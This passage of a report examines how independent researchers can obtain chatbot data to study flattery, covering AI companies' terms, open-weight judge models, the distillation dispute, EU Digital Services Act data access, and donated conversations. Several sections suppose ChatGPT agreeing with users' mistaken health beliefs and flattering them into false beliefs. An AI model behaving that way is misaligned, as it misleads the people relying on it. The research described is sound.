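Anthropic gives both safety and commercial reasons for its rule. It says that models trained on Claude's outputs would lack Claude's safeguards, that it could not monitor their use, and that customers could use its investment to build direct competitors. The safety argument is reasonable for a powerful chatbot but much weaker for a reward model that can only produce a score. Anthropic could give standing permission to train reward models for safety research without losing much protection.

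Researchers can avoid most of these limits by using an open-weight model as the judge. They can run it on their own computers, so private conversations never have to leave the university. A company may change or withdraw a model it hosts, but researchers can keep the same version of an open-weight model for years, which lets other groups repeat the study.

Several research groups have released models built specifically for judging, including Prometheus 2 and Auto-J. Few developers report using them in training, and Lambert thinks a leading general model is usually good enough unless the task depends on private information. However, compar:IA's organizers found that the makers of some open-weight models also limit training on their outputs.

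### The dispute over distillation

Training a model on a stronger model's outputs is called distillation, and using a closed model's judgements to train another model can be a form of it. The technique is common and not in itself illegal, though it can break a company's terms.

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026) reports that Chinese officials had defended distillation in July as a standard technique. An unnamed American official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, but two people familiar with the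 Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

The agencies accused companies, not universities, but stricter enforcement could still affect research, because a safety study can look much like distillation to a company monitoring for unusual use. Shapira and colleagues generated 128 answers to each question in their study of flattery. Doing the same with 1,000 questions on a closed model would take 128,000 requests, many about the same subjects, and an automatic system might block the account. Companies could prevent this by approving research accounts in advance.

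Researchers could also lose some of their best alternatives to closed models. Alibaba and Moonshot publish open-weight models that outsiders can use as judges. If those companies depend heavily on distillation, a successful crackdown on it would slow their releases and make safety groups more dependent on the closed models whose terms restrict them.

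## Laws that give researchers access to platform data

The company that holds a chatbot's conversations and ratings normally decides who sees them. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act (DSA) takes part of this decision away from the largest online services. Article 40 of the DSA lets independent researchers request private data from these services to study "systemic risks", such as harm to elections, public health, children or users' mental well-being. The EU rules on Google's search data help competitors instead.

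### Which chatbots the law covers

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act applies only to online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated. On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine and Reddit a very large platform (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Both services have until January 2027 to comply, so as of early December 2026 OpenAI does not yet have to give researchers any data under Article 40.

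The DSA has no category for chatbots. The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that counts as a search engine because it can search the web. OpenAI did not contest this, as Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) notes in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*. According to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, the EU's General Court has so far ruled against Zalando, Amazon and Stripchat in their challenges to their designations, though Zalando and Amazon have appealed.

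It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. OpenAI counts 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, but many conversations involve no search. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) compares ChatGPT to Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not for its private messaging. By that logic, a chat without search, such as one about a failing marriage, might fall outside the law. But companies must also assess risks from "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think ordinary chat may be one. ChatGPT can search without being asked, so one conversation can contain answers that use search and answers that don't, which would make them hard to separate.

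The Commission had designated no other AI assistant by mid-October 2026, so researchers cannot use Article 40 to request Claude conversations. Grok may be different because it is part of X, which the Commission designated in 2023. A Commission source quoted in Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* said the conclusion about ChatGPT would have been different if ChatGPT had been built into a social network, as Grok is. The Commission is investigating Grok under the DSA, which suggests researchers could request Grok data from X.

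### How a request works

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the procedure for private data:

1. **Application.** The researcher applies through an online portal, either to the regulator in their own country or to the one where the company has its EU base. For ChatGPT, the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, makes the final decision either way.
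2. **Vetting.** The regulator decides within 80 working days, or about 16 weeks, though it can take longer if it gives reasons.
3. **Formal request.** If the regulator approves, it sends the company a "reasoned request" that states which data to provide, by when and how.
4. **Objection.** The company can ask for changes if it does not have the data, or if providing it would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets.
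5. **Mediation.** A company that loses its objection can ask for mediation at its own expense, which can take another 65 working days. The regulator doesn't have to take part, and its decision stands if the two sides fail to agree.

Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* lists seven conditions for access. Researchers must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to protect the data. They must also show that they need the data, that the project concerns systemic risks in the EU, and that they will publish the results free of charge.

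EU law counts non-profit bodies as research organizations if research is their main purpose, so an independent safety group could qualify. However, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) cites a September talk in which Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS said that only researchers at academic institutions can apply. A group without a university partner should therefore check with the regulator before applying. Applicants do not have to be based in the EU.

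Commercial concerns do not automatically justify refusing researchers access to data, though they can lead to stricter conditions. This is much better for researchers than American antitrust law, under which a company can nearly always find a business reason to refuse.

The delegated regulation gives examples of data, including people's interactions with a service, their individual histories and the results of trials of new features, but it doesn't define the term. *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) argues that platforms exploit this by offering only anonymized totals and ready-made datasets. Companies must publish catalogues of the data they hold, but researchers can ask for data the catalogues omit.

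The regulator decides whether the company sends the researcher a copy of the data or provides access in a secure computing environment, which an outside organization may run. That environment must have enough computing power for the project. The company should also let researchers use their own analytical tools and give them the documentation they need to understand the data. These rules could prevent some of the problems that publishers reported when they inspected OpenAI's training data.

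### A request for ChatGPT conversations

Suppose a five-person non-profit in Brussels wants to know whether ChatGPT agrees with people's mistaken beliefs about their health, and whether users reward it for doing so. The non-profit applies for access to the data with a university partner in January 2027. Nobody has tested the law on a chatbot, so the results in the table are predictions.

| What the group requests | Likely result | Main reason |
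|---|---|---|
| 20,000 de-identified health conversations in which ChatGPT searched the web | Could succeed | The DSA covers search and lists public health as a risk |
| 20,000 similar conversations without a search | Uncertain | Ordinary chat may not be covered |
| Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down on those answers | Could succeed if the group gets the conversations | Ratings are a form of interaction data |
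| Six months of chats from each of 500 heavy users | Difficult | Long histories are hard to anonymize |
| Results of user trials of new models | Could succeed under strict conditions | The regulation lists such trials as an example |
| The comparisons used to train the reward model | Would probably fail | The link to a risk in the EU is indirect, and OpenAI would cite trade secrets |
| Permission to train and release a reward model | Would probably fail | Researchers may use the data only to study systemic risks |

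Researchers must first consider whether public data would be enough. The health conversations on compar:IA are public, but they do not come from ChatGPT's users, and the site cannot track one person over time.

The group would also need to name a legal basis for using health data, which European privacy law protects especially strictly, and should write an assessment of the risks to users. OpenAI would not need to ask its users for consent, because Article 40 legally requires it to provide the data. It also could not easily claim that de-identifying the data was impossible, since it has already de-identified 20 million conversations for the publishers' lawsuit.

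If the group applied on 4 January, it should get a decision around the end of April. An objection followed by full mediation could delay the data until late summer. The first two rows matter most, because comparing answers with and without a search would show whether reading web pages makes ChatGPT more willing to correct people. If the regulator allows only the first row, the group will learn little about flattery in ordinary chat.

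### The first year of requests

The portal opened on 28 October 2025. By 19 May 2026, regulators had received 49 applications, mostly for social media data, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). That is fewer than two a week across the EU. In Germany, researchers had withdrawn six of the first eight applications by the end of 2025, PPC Land reports in *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026).

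In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe their failed application for TikTok data on paid political content during Romania's 2024 presidential election. Their team, from two Dutch universities, applied on the day the portal opened and received a refusal on 19 February, about 80 working days later.

The Irish regulator found that the application failed five of the seven conditions. The researchers worked full time at universities but could not prove it, because their documents were not in one of the regulator's official languages. They had also said too little about their independence, their security measures, their need for the data and how they would protect people's privacy when publishing. Two members of the team had taken part in a European pilot of the procedure, so inexperience does not fully explain the refusal.

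Goanta and Iamnitchi now advise researchers to treat an application as a legal case brought by the whole university, with help from its lawyers, data protection officer and security staff. A small safety group rarely has these specialists, which is another reason to find a university partner.

Sources disagree about whether anyone has obtained data through vetted access. Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote on 4 September that AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit, was already using vetted access to investigate Google's AI summaries. Twelve days later, Bruns wrote in notes on Weller's talk that regulators had not approved any requests. AlgorithmWatch may have applied but not yet received data. In *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the law firm Matheson still expected the Irish regulator to issue its first formal request.

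### Public posts and the fine on X

A separate rule, Article 40(12), covers data that anyone can see on a designated service. Researchers, including those at non-profit groups, can apply directly to the company without being vetted by a regulator, but they must still be studying systemic risks in the EU.

This rule will be of little use for studying ChatGPT, because nearly all of its conversations are private. It could be more useful for Reddit, whose posts and scores are public and whose own research programme may exclude groups without a university partner. A safety group could ask for recent threads to study whether voters upvote bad medical advice. Access to private records, such as when each person voted, would require vetting, but it would let researchers measure how much early votes help a reply.

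The Commission has already enforced the rule on public data. On 5 December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly because X's terms barred eligible researchers from scraping public posts and its application process put unnecessary obstacles in their way. The fine also covered X's misleading blue checkmarks and poor advertising records. The decision suggests that a designated platform can't use a general ban on scraping to keep out researchers who qualify under Article 40.

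The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, which is enough to put real pressure on OpenAI, but it works slowly. It first fined the shopping site Temu two years after designating it, in a case about illegal products. At that pace, it would first fine OpenAI in August 2028.

### Conversations that users donate

Researchers can also ask users for their conversations. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to a free copy of their personal data, normally within a month. They can also receive the data they have provided in a format that other software can read, and pass it on. ChatGPT users can export whole conversations, delete anything too private and give the rest to a university without OpenAI having to approve the project.

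Some projects make data donation easier with a browser extension. One of these, ShareLM, lets people contribute their chats with various models. They can review or delete a chat before it leaves their computer, and can rate a whole conversation or a single answer.

In *MonitrLLM*, Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) describe an extension that also asks what the user wanted and whether they got it. They tested it for two weeks with 26 students at an American university, who sent in 206 reports on their ChatGPT conversations. One report a day from each student would have produced 364. Twelve of the 206 were unusable because the link to the conversation had stopped working, which left 194. The students could win one of six $50 gift cards, so the prizes cost about $1.55 per usable conversation.

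The students gave their conversations an average of 4.19 out of 5, yet 23.1% had failed to achieve what they wanted. Conversations with several exchanges failed 2.5 times as often as those with only one. Many of these failures would not have shown up in the ratings alone. But Ojewale and colleagues counted a failure only if the student's rating or comments indicated one. If ChatGPT had flattered a student into keeping a false belief, the student might report a success, so a study of flattery would need someone else to check the answers.

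Donors also choose what to send. Ojewale and colleagues asked students to pick conversations worth reflecting on and to leave out sensitive ones. This protects the students but removes many of the most revealing chats.

The people who donate may also differ from those who don't. Suppose a chatbot has seriously misled 100 of its 1,000 users. If 10 of those 100 donate their chats, along with 180 of the other 900, only 5.3% of donors will have been misled, compared with 10% of all users. More donations would not correct this bias, so donation works better for finding kinds of failure than for estimating how common they are. A random sample from the company would avoid the problem.

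### The position in the United States

No American federal law gives independent researchers a right to access an AI company's conversations or ratings, and neither do state laws on frontier AI. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, and New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties. Researchers can learn more about what a company promises from the published plans, but not about how its users react to the model.

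The closest American proposal to Article 40 is the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which senators first introduced in 2021. It would have let researchers approved by the National Science Foundation request data from large social media companies. Congress has not passed it, and it might not have covered private chatbots because it was written for sites where people share posts.

Other proposals would protect researchers who collect their own evidence. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues called for a "safe harbor", in which AI companies would promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts for testing models in good faith. A company could do this without a new law. It would help researchers who need to send a model thousands of questions to study flattery, but it would not give them access to users' chats.

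Also in 2024, the US Copyright Office considered whether to let researchers bypass technical barriers when studying bias and other harms in AI models. It recommended against exempting them from the law that prohibits this, reasoning that companies' control over accounts, not that law, caused most of their difficulties.

American researchers can apply to the Irish regulator under the DSA. They would have to study risks in the EU and arrange a lawful transfer of any personal data that left Europe. A study of how ChatGPT flatters European users could still reveal faults that affect Americans, especially if OpenAI uses the same model in both places.
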